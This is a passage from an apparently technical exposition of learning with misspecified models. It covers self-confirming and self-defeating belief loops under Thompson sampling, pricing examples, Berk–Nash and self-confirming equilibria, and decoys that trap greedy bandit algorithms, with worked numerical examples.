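At first, chance affects belief more than the drift does. At even belief in the scaled-down example, the log-odds rise by 0.004 per round on average, so the drift would need about 250 rounds to move them by 1. The noise in a single round has a standard deviation of 0.2, so noise typically moves the log-odds that far within 25 rounds. In that time, a run of good or bad rewards can take an agent from even belief to 27% or 73%. The average evidence still favours ν at both levels, but much more strongly at 73%,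 where the agent plays action 1 more often.

### The cost of the wrong ending

If belief settles on γ in the unscaled example, the agent plays action 2 forever and has a regret of 0.4 per round. If belief settles on ν, the agent's average regret per round shrinks to zero. An average over many agents hides this split. In the scaled-down version, where the gap is 0.04, the long-run regret of agents with an even prior averages about 0.009 per round, but each agent's is either 0.04 or zero. Using the threshold belief as the selection probability would put the average at 0.03, more than three times the correct figure.

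Poor results do not correct the agent's belief. Once it has settled on γ in the unscaled example, the agent expects 1 per round from action 2 but receives only 0.2. Bayes' rule compares the models only with each other, and ν's prediction of −1 is even further off, so each round of disappointing rewards makes the agent more certain of γ.

The better action isn't always the more likely one to be selected, because the selection probability depends on evidence and not directly on rewards. Suppose ν = (0.15, −0.1), γ = (−0.05, 0.1), and the true average rewards are 0.06 and 0.03. Action 1 yields twice as much as action 2, and ν correctly ranks it first. But action 1's average reward is only 0.01 above the midpoint of the two models' predictions for it, while action 2's is 0.03 above its own midpoint. The drifts are 0.002 and −0.006, with a step variance of 0.04 as before, so a = 0.3 and b = 0.1.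 From an even prior, about 76% of agents settle on γ and therefore on action 2, which yields half as much.

Under uniform dominance the wrong ending can be certain, even if the winning model is exactly right about the better action. Let ν = (1, 0.9) and γ = (0, 0.5), with true averages of 0.6 and 0.9. The drift toward ν is 0.1 under action 1 and 0.08 under action 2, so belief settles on ν whatever the prior. The agent then settles on action 1, which ν rates higher, and loses 0.3 per round. Model ν's only error is to overstate action 1 by 0.4, but γ understates it by 0.6, so plays of action 1 still strengthen belief in ν on average.

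## When each model is refuted by its own action

Lock-in happens because each model gains support when the agent acts on it. If the drifts have the opposite signs (Δ1 < 0 < Δ2), each model loses support instead, so the agent's belief never settles.

Dai and colleagues illustrate this with the same two models as before, ν = (1, −1) and γ = (−1, 1), but with true averages of −0.2 for action 1 and −0.6 for action 2. The drifts are then −0.4 and 1.2. An agent that is nearly sure of ν plays action 1 and expects to earn 1 per round, but earns −0.2 on average. This is closer to γ's prediction of −1, so the agent moves towards γ and starts to play action 2. γ's prediction for action 2 is 1, but the agent earns −0.6 on average. This is closer to ν's prediction of −1, so the agent moves back towards ν. As with strict self-confirmation, this can happen only if both models are wrong.

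### Why belief has no limit

Belief cannot converge to ν. If it did, the agent would eventually play action 1 almost every round, and the log-odds would fall by about 0.4 per round, but convergence to ν requires them to rise without limit. Belief cannot converge to γ for the same reason. It also cannot converge to a value in between, because each reward moves the log-odds by about 2 in one direction or the other, even at the threshold belief, where the average drift is zero.

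What does settle down is the distribution of belief. Dai and colleagues prove that, after enough rounds, the chance of finding the agent's belief in any given range approaches a fixed number that does not depend on the prior. Their proof follows the squared distance between the log-odds s and their value at the threshold, s*. In one round this changes on average by

2(s − s*)μ(s) + E[Z²],

where μ(s) is the average drift and Z is the random step. The first term is negative on both sides of the threshold, because the drift points back towards it, and it grows with distance. The second term is the effect of noise. It is always positive but stays between about 4.2 and 5.4 in the example. Far enough out, the first term outweighs the second, so the squared distance falls on average. With these numbers, that happens once belief in ν is below about 16% or above about 99.8%. From any starting point,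 the average wait until belief returns to the range between them is therefore finite.

The self-defeating agent's average wait to return to doubt is finite, unlike that of an observer who cannot decide between two equally good models of a coin. The observer's belief also swings forever, but no drift pulls it back, and the average wait for a return is infinite. The observer therefore spends a shrinking share of the time in doubt, while the self-defeating agent's share stays constant. The long-run distribution of the agent's belief covers every value strictly between 0 and 1, so the agent will at some point be 99.99% sure of ν and later 99.99% sure of γ.

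### How often the agent plays each action

Dai and colleagues define the long-run share of action 1 as the average belief under this distribution, and they do not calculate it further. It has a simple formula, which follows from the fact that the log-odds keep returning to the same range. Over many rounds, their average change per round must be zero. If α is the share of rounds in which the agent plays action 1, then

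αΔ1 + (1 − α)Δ2 = 0, so α = Δ2/(Δ2 − Δ1).

In the example, the agent plays action 1 in a share 1.2/1.6, or 0.75, of rounds. Over a thousand rounds, about 750 plays of action 1 lower the log-odds by 300, and about 250 plays of action 2 raise them by 300. The formula for this share is the same as the one for the threshold belief, and here the two are equal.

Action 1 yields 0.4 more than action 2, and the agent plays action 2 a quarter of the time, so its regret averages 0.1 per round. An agent stuck on action 2 would lose more, 0.4 per round, but every agent incurs the 0.1 regret, regardless of its prior or early rewards. In 300 simulated runs of 500 rounds each, Dai and colleagues found that belief kept oscillating and average regret stayed positive.

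The agent can play the worse action more often. Suppose the models' predictions for the two actions are ν = (2, −1) and γ = (0, 1), and the true average rewards are 0.1 and −0.1. The first action is better by 0.2, but its average is far below 1, the midpoint of the two predictions for it, while the second action's average is only slightly below its own midpoint of 0. The drifts are −1.8 and 0.2, so the agent plays the better action in only one round out of ten and averages 0.18 less reward per round than if it always played that action. The shares depend on how strongly each action's data count against the model that recommended it, and the size of the rewards affects the shares only through that evidence.

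### Near-certainty that keeps changing sides

An average belief of 0.75 could describe an agent that is always about 75% sure of ν, or one that is certain of ν three quarters of the time and certain of γ for the rest. The shape of the distribution would show which is closer, but Dai and colleagues do not give it. The approximation below is not from their paper. Like the earlier formula for the odds of each ending, it assumes that steps are small and have the same variance v² under both actions.

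In the long run, the flow of probability past any value of the log-odds must be zero. The drift carries probability towards the threshold at a rate μ(s)f(s), where f is the density, and noise spreads it back out at a rate v²f′(s)/2. Setting the two equal gives f′/f = 2μ/v². The solution is proportional to π^a(1 − π)^b, with

a = 2Δ2/v² and b = −2Δ1/v².

Rewriting the density in terms of belief instead of log-odds lowers each exponent by one and gives a beta distribution with parameters a and b. Its mean is a/(a + b), the share derived above.

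Dividing all the averages in the example by ten makes the steps small. The models become (0.1, −0.1) and (−0.1, 0.1), and the true averages become −0.02 and −0.06, which gives a = 0.6 and b = 0.2. Both parameters are below 1, so the density is highest at the two ends. The agent is more than 95% sure of one model or the other just over half the time, and its belief is within five percentage points of its average only about 6% of the time.

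Agents do not always swing this widely. For normally distributed rewards, b is the distance between action 1's true average and the midpoint of the two models' predictions for it, divided by half the gap between those predictions. The parameter a is the same ratio for action 2. Each parameter is below 1 if the true average lies between the two predictions and above 1 if it lies outside them. If the true averages stay at −0.02 and −0.06 but the models' predictions shrink to ±0.01, both actions yield less reward on average than either model predicts. Then a becomes 6 and b becomes 2, and the agent spends most of its time moderately unsure which model is right.

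| Belief in ν | Predictions of ±0.1 | Predictions of ±0.01 |
|---|---|---|
| Below 0.05 | 5% of the time | Almost never |
| 0.05 to 0.95 | 48% | 96% |
| Above 0.95 | 47% | 4% |
| Average belief | 0.75 | 0.75 |

Both agents play action 1 three quarters of the time and have the same regret, so their average rewards would not tell them apart.

An agent whose beliefs swing widely can also look as if it has settled on one model. With predictions of ±0.1, the belief of an agent that is 99.9% sure of ν takes more than a thousand rounds on average to fall to 90%, although many of the falls are much quicker. Someone who watched the agent for a few hundred rounds could easily conclude that it had finished learning.

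Over a longer period, the reversals are evidence that something is wrong. Esponda and Pouzo note in their 2016 paper that an agent's prior makes it certain that its beliefs will converge, but they may not converge if the truth is not among its models. An agent that is 99% sure of ν should give itself at most about a 1% chance of ever becoming 99% sure of γ, and about a one-in-a-million chance of three such reversals in a row. A self-defeating agent will go through far more than three, but it cannot conclude that both models are wrong, because its posterior only divides probability between ν and γ. An agent in a self-confirming loop usually sees no such evidence, because its confidence mostly grows after some early wavering.

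### A seller with the wrong demand slope

Dai and colleagues' pricing example shows how the same pair of models can produce either regime. The seller is the one from earlier with two demand models, but price is now measured in units twice as large. At price p, the high-demand model predicts sales of 12 − 2p and the low-demand model 8 − 2p. Both have a slope of 2, so sales fall by 2 when the price rises by 1. Revenue is price times sales, so the best price is the intercept divided by twice the slope, which is 3 under the high-demand model and 2 under the low-demand one. Sales have a noise variance of 1, and the seller uses Thompson sampling.

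| | At price 3 | At price 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Sales predicted by the high-demand model | 6 | 8 |
| Sales predicted by the low-demand model | 2 | 4 |
| Midpoint | 4 | 6 |
| True sales if demand is 7.5 − p | 4.5 | 5.5 |
| Drift towards the high-demand model | +2 | −2 |
| True sales if demand is 12.5 − 3p | 3.5 | 6.5 |
| Drift towards the high-demand model | −2 | +2 |

The drift at each price is the gap between the two predictions, which is always 4, multiplied by how far true sales lie above the midpoint.

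When the true slope is 1, customers react less to price than the seller thinks. This is the self-confirming case from earlier, so the seller settles permanently on one price. The two drifts are equally strong, so a seller with an even prior is equally likely to end at either price. The high price earns 13.5 per period and the low price 11, so half of such sellers earn 2.5 less per period than they could.

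When the true slope is 3, customers react more than the seller thinks. Both models predict that cutting the price from 3 to 2 will raise sales by 2, but it actually raises them by 3. Sales are therefore lower than expected at the high price, which favours the low-demand model, and higher than expected at the low price, which favours the high-demand model. The seller keeps switching and charges each price half the time. The low price now earns 13 and the high price 10.5, so every seller loses 1.25 per period on average. This equals the average loss across the sellers with an even prior in the first case, where half lost 2.5 and half lost nothing. Demand never changes, though an outsider who saw these prices might suspect that it did, and Dai and colleagues stress that more data will not end the price variation.

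Their verbal explanation of this case is that sales fall below both models' predictions at the high price and exceed both at the low price. This is a stronger condition than the formula requires. At the high price, sales only need to be below the midpoint of the two predictions. In the table they are 3.5, which is still above the low-demand model's prediction of 2.

The slope error determines which of the two regimes is possible, and the true intercept determines whether that regime occurs. Raising the intercept raises sales by the same amount at both prices, so it raises both drifts. With a true slope of 1, the loop is self-confirming only if the true intercept is between 7 and 8. With a true slope of 3, it is self-defeating only if the intercept is between 12 and 13. Outside these ranges, one model dominates. For example, if demand is 13.5 − 3p, sales are above the midpoint at both prices.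 The seller therefore becomes certain of the high-demand model and settles on a price of 3, which earns 13.5 per period, although a price of 2 would earn 15.

### Nyarko's monopolist

An agent can switch endlessly without choosing at random. *Learning in mis-specified models and the possibility of cycles* (Nyarko, 1991) describes a monopolist with a wrong model of demand who can switch between prices forever. Dai and colleagues credit this as the first example of such a cycle.

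Esponda and Pouzo's 2016 paper has a more general version with a worked example. A monopolist can charge 2 or 10, and true sales average 34 at the low price and 2 at the high one. The monopolist believes demand is a straight line with an intercept between 33 and 40 and a slope between 3 and 3.5. The only line through both true averages has an intercept of 42 and a slope of 4, both outside those ranges.

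If the monopolist always charged 10, it would come to believe in lines that correctly predict sales of 2 at that price. But all of those lines also predict sales of at least 26.8 at a price of 2, for a revenue of more than 53 instead of 20, so it would want to switch. If it always charged 2, the best-fitting line would have an intercept of 40 and a slope of 3, which correctly predicts sales of 34 at that price. But that line also predicts sales of 10 at a price of 10, for a revenue of 100 instead of 68, so the monopolist would raise its price and find that it earns only 20. The monopolist can't settle on either price, which follows from a general result in *Limit Points of Endogenous Misspecified Learning* (Fudenberg, Lanzani and Strack, 2021) that an agent can settle on an action only if that action is optimal under the models that best fit its data.

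The share of periods at each price can still settle. Esponda and Pouzo find that the two prices look equally profitable when the monopolist has charged 2 in 35 periods out of 36. The best-fitting line then has an intercept of 40 and a slope of 10/3, and both prices appear to earn about 66.7. If the monopolist has charged 2 more often than that, the estimated slope is lower and a price of 10 looks better; if less often, a price of 2 looks better. Each choice pushes the share back towards 35/36, by less and less as the history gets longer. Esponda, Pouzo and Yamamoto (2019), in *Asymptotic Behavior of Bayesian Learners with Misspecified Models*, use this approach to show that the shares converge in some of Nyarko's examples, even though the price does not. They study an agent that never randomises, to show that a fixed mix of actions can still describe its long-run behaviour. They also give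 examples in which the shares never settle.

This monopolist and the Thompson sampler both end up with the mix of actions at which the evidence balances, but only the monopolist's belief settles. It converges to the line that makes the two prices look equally good, while the price keeps changing. An agent with two models has no intermediate model to converge to, so its belief has to keep changing too. Dai and colleagues place their self-defeating regime outside the framework of Berk–Nash equilibrium for this reason. The sampler's action shares, 75% action 1 and 25% action 2, still match an equilibrium. Models ν and γ fit equally well at those shares, so an equilibrium allows any split of belief between them, including the even split at which the two actions look equally good. The sampler's belief never stays at that even split for long.

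Patience can also prevent an agent from settling, but the monopolist switches without it, because it always charges the price that looks best for the current period. In *Dynamic Concern for Misspecification*, Lanzani finds another kind of cycle in an agent that suspects the true model is missing from its set. The agent acts more cautiously when its models have fit past data badly and less cautiously when they have fit well, so its behaviour can cycle.

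### The same slope error with many possible intercepts

The seller in Dai and colleagues' example switches prices forever partly because it considers only two possible intercepts, 12 and 8. They point out that the same slope error leads to a stable price if the seller considers a continuum of intercepts and always charges the price that looks best.

Suppose true demand is again 12.5 − 3p and the seller still believes that the slope is 2. At any price p, the intercept that fits its sales is 12.5 − p, and the best price for that intercept is (12.5 − p)/4. This equals the current price when p is 2.5. The seller then believes that the intercept is 10, predicts sales of 5 and sells 5 on average, so nothing prompts it to change its price. A seller that starts at 3 and refits to its latest sales moves to about 2.38 and then to about 2.53, and each step cuts its distance from 2.5 to a quarter. The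 price that would actually earn the most is about 2.08, but at 2.5 the seller still earns 12.5 per period, compared with an average of 11.75 when it alternates between 3 and 2.

The extra intercepts also remove the lock-in. If true demand is 7.5 − p, the fitted intercept is 7.5 + p and the fitted model's best price is (7.5 + p)/4, which again has a single stable solution at 2.5. The seller now reaches this price wherever it starts, but it is below the true best price of 3.75. Heidhues, Kőszegi and Strack (2021) prove convergence for a wider class of problems in which actions and unknown quantities are continuous and a single number can summarise the agent's beliefs. They contrast this with Nyarko's monopolist, whose beliefs do not converge.

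## Getting stuck when the true model is among the candidates

An agent can settle on the wrong action even if one of its models is exactly right. Suppose two actions give average rewards of 0.5 and 0.8, with normal noise of variance 1. The agent has the true model, (0.5, 0.8), and a false one, (0.5, 0.3). Action 1 is better under the false model, which correctly predicts that action's average reward. Every reward from action 1 is equally likely under both models, so Δ1 is zero. Each reward from action 2 would add an average of 0.125 to the log-odds of the true model, but an agent that comes to prefer action 1 stops taking action 2, so its belief stops changing.

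This loop is weaker than the self-confirming one. It can leave the agent 70% sure of the false model forever, instead of almost certain.

### When it pays to stop learning

The seller in Rothschild's 1974 paper weighs the profit it expects from each price now against the value of what it would learn, and it discounts later profits. It can stop experimenting before it learns the truth, because an experiment costs money now and early bad luck can make the later benefit look too small to justify that cost.

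*A Note on Self-confirming Equilibrium and Stochastic Control* (Battigalli and Lanzani, 2016) gives a simple example. A safe action always pays 2, and a risky action pays either 3 or 0. Under the favourable model, the risky action pays 3 five times out of six, for an average of 2.5. Under the unfavourable model, it pays 3 half the time, for an average of 1.5. Because the safe action pays 2 under both models, its payoff gives the agent no evidence about which model is true. Once the agent chooses the safe action, its belief stops changing, so it chooses the safe action in every later round.

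Suppose the favourable model is true, the agent initially gives it a probability of 60%, and the agent cares only about the current round. It then plays the risky action while this probability is above one half. A payoff of 0 is three times as likely under the unfavourable model, so a 0 in the first round cuts the probability to one third, and the agent switches to the safe action forever. This happens one time in six. A 3 followed by a 0 also leaves the probability below one half. The agent has about a 41% chance of eventually switching to the safe action, after which it loses 0.5 per round.

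A more patient agent keeps trying the risky action for longer. Suppose that it values each round at 0.9 times the one before, and that its belief in the favourable model has fallen to 40%. Playing the risky action once more yields 0.1 less on average than playing the safe one. If the risky action yields 3, the agent's belief rises to 53%, and the risky action looks slightly better than the safe one. Even if the agent had to commit to one action after this trial, the expected gain over all later rounds would be worth 0.15, which is more than the expected loss of 0.1 from the trial.

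When the agent's belief in the favourable model falls to 5%, the trial is no longer worthwhile. It lowers the expected immediate payoff by 0.45, and even if one play revealed the truth completely, the expected gain would be only 0.225. Given what it knows, the agent is right to stop, even though the favourable model is true. Battigalli and Lanzani show that a more patient agent stops at a lower belief. But if the agent discounts the future at all, a long enough run of zeros will still bring it to that belief. They also prove that, under mild conditions, an optimal agent that gives the truth some initial probability always ends in a self-confirming equilibrium, where its action is optimal given its belief and the data do not contradict that belief.

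If the unfavourable model is true, the agent is certain to stop eventually. It then plays the better action forever without becoming sure that this action is better.

### Prices that teach nothing

Rothschild's seller had only a few prices to choose from, so any experiment meant a sizeable change. McLennan (1984), in *Price dispersion and incomplete learning in the long run*, found that a seller can also get stuck when it has a continuous range of prices and could experiment at almost no cost by changing its price very slightly. For some pairs of linear demand curves, an optimal seller's price can converge to the uninformative price, where the two curves cross.

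Small experiments do not solve the problem because they teach the seller very little. If the seller already prefers the uninformative price, moving away from it by a small amount δ loses profit in proportion to δ². The gap between the two models' predictions grows in proportion to δ, so the KL divergence between them grows in proportion to δ². The lost profit and the information gained therefore shrink at the same rate as δ gets smaller, and whether the experiment is worthwhile depends on how much the seller cares about the future.

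*Controlling a Stochastic Process with Unknown Parameters* (Easley and Kiefer, 1988) shows, in a more general setting, that an optimal agent's belief always settles, but not necessarily on the truth, and that it is sometimes optimal never to learn the truth. *Rational Expectations and Rational Learning* (Blume and Easley, 1993) summarises how this depends on patience when there are two models. If any information, however slight, would be valuable at every belief, a sufficiently patient agent is certain to learn the truth. A sufficiently impatient agent that starts at a belief where the uninformative action looks best will keep that belief forever.

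The safe and risky actions do not meet the condition for the first result. An agent with a 5% belief in the favourable model would still choose the safe action after slightly good news, so such news has no value to it. This is why, in that example, an agent that cares at all about delay is not guaranteed to learn, however patient it is.

Blume and Easley call incomplete learning "delicate". In their model, a producer who chooses only how much to work can get stuck at a level of work that reveals nothing about the technology. If the producer also saves, random changes in output keep changing how much it can invest. It would then stay stuck only if almost every resulting combination of work and investment were uninformative, which is unlikely.

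Harrison and colleagues study a greedy seller that offers a product to one customer at a time and sees only whether the customer buys. The seller has two demand models, one of which is true.

| | Chance of a sale at price p | Best price | Revenue per customer at that price | Revenue per customer at price 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Steep model | 1.4 − 0.9p | 0.78 | 0.544 | 0.5 |
| Flat model | 0.8 − 0.3p | 1.33 | 0.533 | 0.5 |

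Both models give a 50% chance of a sale at a price of 1. The seller charges the price with the highest expected revenue under its current belief, which is exactly 1 when the seller gives the flat model a probability of two thirds. As that probability approaches two thirds, the price approaches 1, the models' predictions get closer, and each customer's decision changes the seller's belief less. Harrison and colleagues prove that with linear demand, the probability can approach this value from either side but never cross it.

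Suppose that the seller starts at even belief. If the flat model is true, the seller is certain to get stuck, because its belief can never rise above two thirds. If the steep model is true, belief ends either at two thirds or at zero, which is the correct answer. The chances follow from the fact that, by the seller's own probabilities, belief must stay at one half on average. If x is the chance of getting stuck when the steep model is true, then

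1/2 = (1/2)(2/3) + (1/2)(2/3)x,

so x is one half. The seller therefore gets stuck three times out of four overall, and then loses about 8% of its possible revenue if the steep model is true and about 6% if the flat one is. Strong initial confidence in the truth helps but is not a complete protection. By the same calculation, a seller that starts 90% sure of the flat model, when it is true, still gets stuck 22% of the time.

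A greedy seller can still learn the true model when the two demand curves cross. In a second example from Harrison and colleagues, the curves are S-shaped and cross at a price of 0.95. Expected revenue has two peaks, one at a low price and one at a high price. When the seller's belief in the second model passes 0.54, the best price jumps from 0.87 to 3.12. The seller never charges a price near 0.95, so it keeps learning and finds the true model exponentially fast. In simulations with 500 customers, its total loss was less than the ideal profit from four customers. In the linear example, the loss equaled the ideal profit from about 27 customers and was still growing steadily.

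### Decoys

Slivkins and colleagues call the false model at the start of this section, (0.5, 0.3), a *decoy*. A decoy is a false model that correctly predicts the average reward of the action it ranks best, even though another action is truly better. A problem is *self-identifiable* if it has no decoy. An agent that knows the set of candidate models and the true average reward of a suboptimal action can then tell that the action is suboptimal.

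Whether a decoy exists depends on which model is true. If the truth were (0.5, 0.3), the other model, (0.5, 0.8), would not be a decoy. An agent that followed it would take action 2, expecting an average of 0.8, and would find that the average is 0.3. Following a false model exposes its error if the model overrates the action it recommends, but not if the model is a decoy, because a decoy is right about that action.

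The greedy rule can therefore fail on problems that are easy by the usual measures and succeed on harder ones. It can fail when the truth is (0.5, 0.8), even though the best action is also the informative one, so confirming the truth loses no reward in the long run. When the truth is (0.5, 0.3), the greedy rule succeeds, although ruling out the other model requires playing the worse action. Slivkins and colleagues use a similar pair of models to show that self-identifiability is not the same as being able to verify the truth while losing little reward.

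### The greedy theorem

The main theorem covers finite sets of actions and candidate models, where the true model is one of the candidates and rewards are normally distributed with variance 1. The agent starts with some data, then repeatedly finds the model with the smallest total squared error on all its data and plays that model's best action. It achieves sublinear regret for any starting data if and only if the problem has no decoy.

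When there is no decoy, the proof shows that the agent cannot play a suboptimal action too often. Let K be the number of actions, and let Γ be the smallest nonzero gap between the true model's prediction for an action and another model's prediction for the same action. Suppose that by round t the agent has played some suboptimal action a number of times proportional to (K/Γ²) log t. Its observed average is then very likely to be within Γ/2 of the truth. Any model that is wrong about this action has built up a larger squared error than the true model, so the agent no longer selects it. The model that the agent does select must be right about the action, and since there is no decoy, that model cannot recommend it. The agent therefore plays something else. Adding this up over all K actions gives an expected regret of at most

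T₀ + C(K/Γ)² log t,

where T₀ is the number of starting rounds and C is a constant.

Slivkins and colleagues describe two chance events that together trap the agent when there is a decoy. The agent starts with one reward from each action. First, for every action except the decoy's best action (the one it predicts will have the highest reward), the starting reward is within Γ/2 of the decoy's prediction, where Γ now measures gaps from the decoy instead of from the truth. Second, the running average reward from the decoy's best action stays within Γ/2 of that action's true value forever. The decoy then fits the data on every action at least as well as any other model, so the agent plays the decoy's best action. This produces data about that action only, so the fit for the other actions never changes, and the agent makes the same choice in the next round.

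Both events have a positive probability, and they are independent because they concern different actions. The agent therefore gets stuck with some probability p, which is at least

e^(−cK/Γ²)

for some constant c. Its expected regret grows at least as fast as p times the gap between the best action and the decoy's favourite, times the number of rounds. This is linear in the number of rounds, however small p is.

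In the two-action example, one unlucky first reward from action 2 is enough to get the agent stuck. Suppose the reward is 0.2 instead of the average of 0.8. The squared error is 0.36 for the true model and 0.01 for the decoy, so the agent selects the decoy and plays action 1. Each later reward from action 1 adds the same error to both models, so the decoy stays ahead by 0.35 forever. The agent earns 0.3 less per round on average than it would from action 2, and only trying action 2 again could correct its choice of model.

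Any first reward below 0.55, the midpoint of 0.8 and 0.3, has the same effect, and this happens about 40% of the time. An agent with a higher first reward plays action 2, but it switches permanently to action 1 if the running average of its rewards from action 2 ever falls below 0.55. Counting these later switches, the agent has about a 69% chance of ending up on action 1. More starting data would help, because the average of a hundred starting rewards from action 2 would be below 0.55 less than 1% of the time.

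The general guarantee is much weaker than this. With ten actions and a gap of 0.1, K/Γ² is 1,000, so the guaranteed probability of failure could be too small to matter in practice. Slivkins and colleagues acknowledge that their failure probabilities may be very small and that the constants in their regret bounds may be very large. The theorem establishes whether failure is possible, but someone choosing an algorithm also needs to know how likely it is.

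They also argue that when the greedy rule succeeds, little of the success is due to the rule itself. Without a decoy, any algorithm achieves sublinear regret if it avoids actions whose average reward it has already determined and knows to be suboptimal. They call this a mild condition that any reasonable algorithm would meet.

The greedy seller with two linear demand curves does not meet this condition. The seller can converge to a price of 1, which has a known average revenue of 0.5 but is not the best price under either model. There is no decoy in this problem, since the models make different predictions at both of their best prices, 0.78 and 1.33. The seller gets stuck because it maximises revenue averaged over the two models, which can lead to a compromise between the models' best prices. If it instead followed the better-fitting model, as the agent in the theorem does, it would charge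 only 0.78 or 1.33. Both prices are informative, so it would learn the truth. Both rules are called "greedy", but they can fail in different problems.

### Which problems have decoys

Slivkins and colleagues find decoys for almost all instances of several standard bandit problems, after rounding the possible rewards and parameters to a finite grid.

In a linear bandit, an action is a list of numbers, and its average reward is a weighted sum of them with unknown weights. For example, suppose an action consists of two settings, each +1 or −1, with true weights of 0.6 and 0.2. The best action is (+1, +1), with an average reward of 0.8, compared with 0.4 for (+1, −1). Under a false model with weights of 0.2 and −0.2, (+1, −1) is the best action and its predicted reward is 0.4. That prediction is correct, so the model is a decoy. The general construction also reverses the setting that matters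 least, then chooses weights that make the resulting action look best and predict its reward correctly.

In a Lipschitz bandit, the learner knows only that similar actions have similar rewards, with a known limit on how quickly rewards can change. Almost any suboptimal action can therefore be the best action under some decoy. Under that decoy, the action has its true reward, and rewards fall in every direction from it as fast as the limit allows.

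Polynomial bandits have rewards that follow a polynomial curve, such as a parabola. Suppose the true curve is 0.8 − (a − 0.5)², where a is the action. A false model with the same shape but a peak of 0.79 at 0.4 is a decoy, because the true curve also has the value 0.79 there. An agent stuck at 0.4 would lose only 0.01 per round. Another decoy has a peak of 0.64 at 0.1, and an agent stuck there would lose 0.16 per round. Both count as failures because regret grows linearly in each case, so the finding that almost all instances fail does not mean that the greedy rule usually performs badly.

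The results are more favourable when the agent sees some information (*context*) before each choice, such as the characteristics of the current customer. A decoy must then be right about its recommended action in every context. In linear problems, enough variety in the contexts makes this impossible. Slivkins and colleagues prove this for cases where each action's context is a list of numbers that varies independently of the other actions' contexts and covers every dimension of the problem. The agent's rewards then provide enough separate equations to work out all the unknown weights, whatever policy it follows. Even tiny variations are enough, which fits earlier findings that the greedy rule works well when contexts contain random noise.

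Varied contexts don't help if the agent's actions never test the feature on which the models disagree. Suppose the reward of one action depends only on a weight that affects no other action. The true weight is 1, which makes this action the best in every context, but a false model sets it to −1 and is otherwise correct. An agent that believes the false model never plays this action, and its experience with the others never reveals the mistake. The greedy rule can also get stuck in Lipschitz problems despite varied contexts, because each reward is informative only about similar contexts and actions.

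Slivkins and colleagues have only a partial result for infinite sets of models, and it still requires a finite number of actions. The greedy rule succeeds if knowing a suboptimal action's average reward to within some margin ε is enough to show that the action is suboptimal. It can fail if every reward function within ε of some decoy is also a candidate. Some problems meet neither condition. The agent's best-fitting model may also keep changing slightly forever, even while the action it recommends stays the same.

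## Which beliefs and actions can last

Each stuck agent described so far holds a belief that makes its action look best, and the action produces no data that would overturn the belief. An equilibrium condition describes such pairs of belief and action directly, so one can list the possible endings of a loop without tracing the rewards that lead to each. An agent may still never reach some of these endings, or may reach them only from certain starting beliefs.

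### Beliefs that the data never contradict

In a *self-confirming equilibrium*, the agent's action is optimal given its belief, and every model it still considers possible correctly predicts the distribution of rewards from that action. The belief may be wrong about actions the agent does not take. In the earlier decoy example, the true average rewards are 0.5 for action 1 and 0.8 for action 2, while the false model predicts 0.5 and 0.3, so it is right about action 1. An agent that gives the false model probability q expects 0.8 − 0.5q from action 2, which is no better than action 1 when q is at least 0.6. Action 1 therefore forms a self-confirming equilibrium with any belief that gives the false model a probability of at least 0.6.

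Fudenberg and Levine introduced the concept for games in 1993. They later studied which of these false beliefs can last among patient people, who have a reason to experiment. *Superstition and Rational Learning* (2006) takes its example from the Code of Hammurabi, a set of Babylonian laws almost 4,000 years old. One law required a person accused of a crime to jump into the river. If he drowned, his accuser took his house. If he survived, he took the accuser's house and the accuser was put to death.

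This law deters crime if people believe that the guilty drown in the river and the innocent survive. Witnesses then name the real criminal because they expect to die for a false accusation, and criminals expect to drown. If nobody commits crimes, nobody sees the ordeal, so people never see evidence against their belief, even though drowning doesn't depend on guilt.

A patient person might commit a crime to find out what happens. A truthful witness would accuse him, and the river might well drown him. This tests only his belief that the river is dangerous to the guilty, which is true. He also believes that it would spare an innocent person, which is false, but only a witness can test that, by accusing someone falsely. Crimes are rare, so witnesses seldom get the chance to accuse anyone, and the answer is worth little to them. Suppose that knowing it would gain a witness 1 at each later opportunity,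 and that she values each period at 0.99 times the one before. With an opportunity in every period, the knowledge would be worth 99. With one opportunity per thousand periods on average, it would be worth about 0.1, which hardly justifies risking her life.

Fudenberg and Levine compare this with the belief that lightning strikes criminals dead. That belief would deter crime just as well, and it is also self-confirming while nobody commits a crime. But anyone can test it by committing a single crime, and opportunities are frequent. Patient people who are not completely certain of the belief will eventually test it, and it will not last.

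### Beliefs that fit better than their rivals

An agent in a misspecified loop usually fails the self-confirming condition because all its models predict badly. In the main example, with ν = (1, −1), γ = (−1, 1) and true averages of 0.6 and 0.2, an agent that has settled on γ keeps expecting 1 and receiving 0.2 on average. Esponda and Pouzo (2016) define a weaker condition, *Berk–Nash equilibrium*, in which the agent's action is optimal given its belief, and the belief gives positive probability only to the models with the smallest KL divergence from the truth under that action. If the agent mixes actions, each action's divergence counts in proportion to how often the agent plays it.

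When one of the agent's models is true, the smallest divergence is zero, so equilibrium beliefs include only models that correctly predict the rewards of the played actions. Berk–Nash equilibrium is then the same as self-confirming equilibrium. If the data also determine the rewards of the other actions, the agent plays the truly best action.

Both endings of the main example satisfy the definition, and so do those of any two-model loop that passes the sign test, because each model then fits better than its rival when the agent takes the action that model recommends. These endings are also strict, meaning the agent would expect to lose by switching actions. In the main example, it would expect to lose 2 per round.

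The main example has a third equilibrium, in which the agent plays action 1 a quarter of the time and its belief is evenly split between the two models. That frequency makes the models fit equally well, and the even split makes the agent willing to mix actions. But no agent would stay there. If a greedy agent's belief in ν rises slightly above one half, it plays only action 1 and becomes more confident in ν. The opposite happens if its belief falls slightly below one half. A Thompson sampler with an even belief plays action 1 half the time, which is too often to keep the evidence balanced.

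Esponda and Pouzo prove that at least one Berk–Nash equilibrium exists when actions and outcomes are finite, though it may require mixing actions. They also prove that if behaviour converges, it converges to a Berk–Nash equilibrium. Once the mix of actions settles down, the data come from a nearly fixed source, so the agent's belief concentrates on the best-fitting models, and its actions must be optimal under such a belief. In the other direction, they prove that an agent can converge to any given equilibrium if it is allowed small mistakes that vanish over time, but this does not establish which equilibria an agent that makes no mistakes can reach.

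### When the best-fitting models tie

In a 2021 paper, Fudenberg and colleagues studied which beliefs and actions can last when agents choose optimally given their beliefs and may care about the future. They found that an equilibrium can be impossible to settle on when models tie for the best fit.

One of their examples is an urn with four white balls, one red and one blue. The agent bets on the colour of a ball, sees the draw and puts the ball back. It wrongly believes that no colour makes up more than half of the six balls. Two compositions then tie for the best fit. Both have three white balls, but the first has two blue and one red, and the second has two red and one blue. Each blue draw doubles the odds of the first composition against the second, and each red draw halves them. After 600 draws, one colour is typically about 14 draws ahead of the other, which makes the odds about 16,000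 to one in favour of the composition with more of that colour. Which colour is ahead keeps changing, so the agent's belief never settles.

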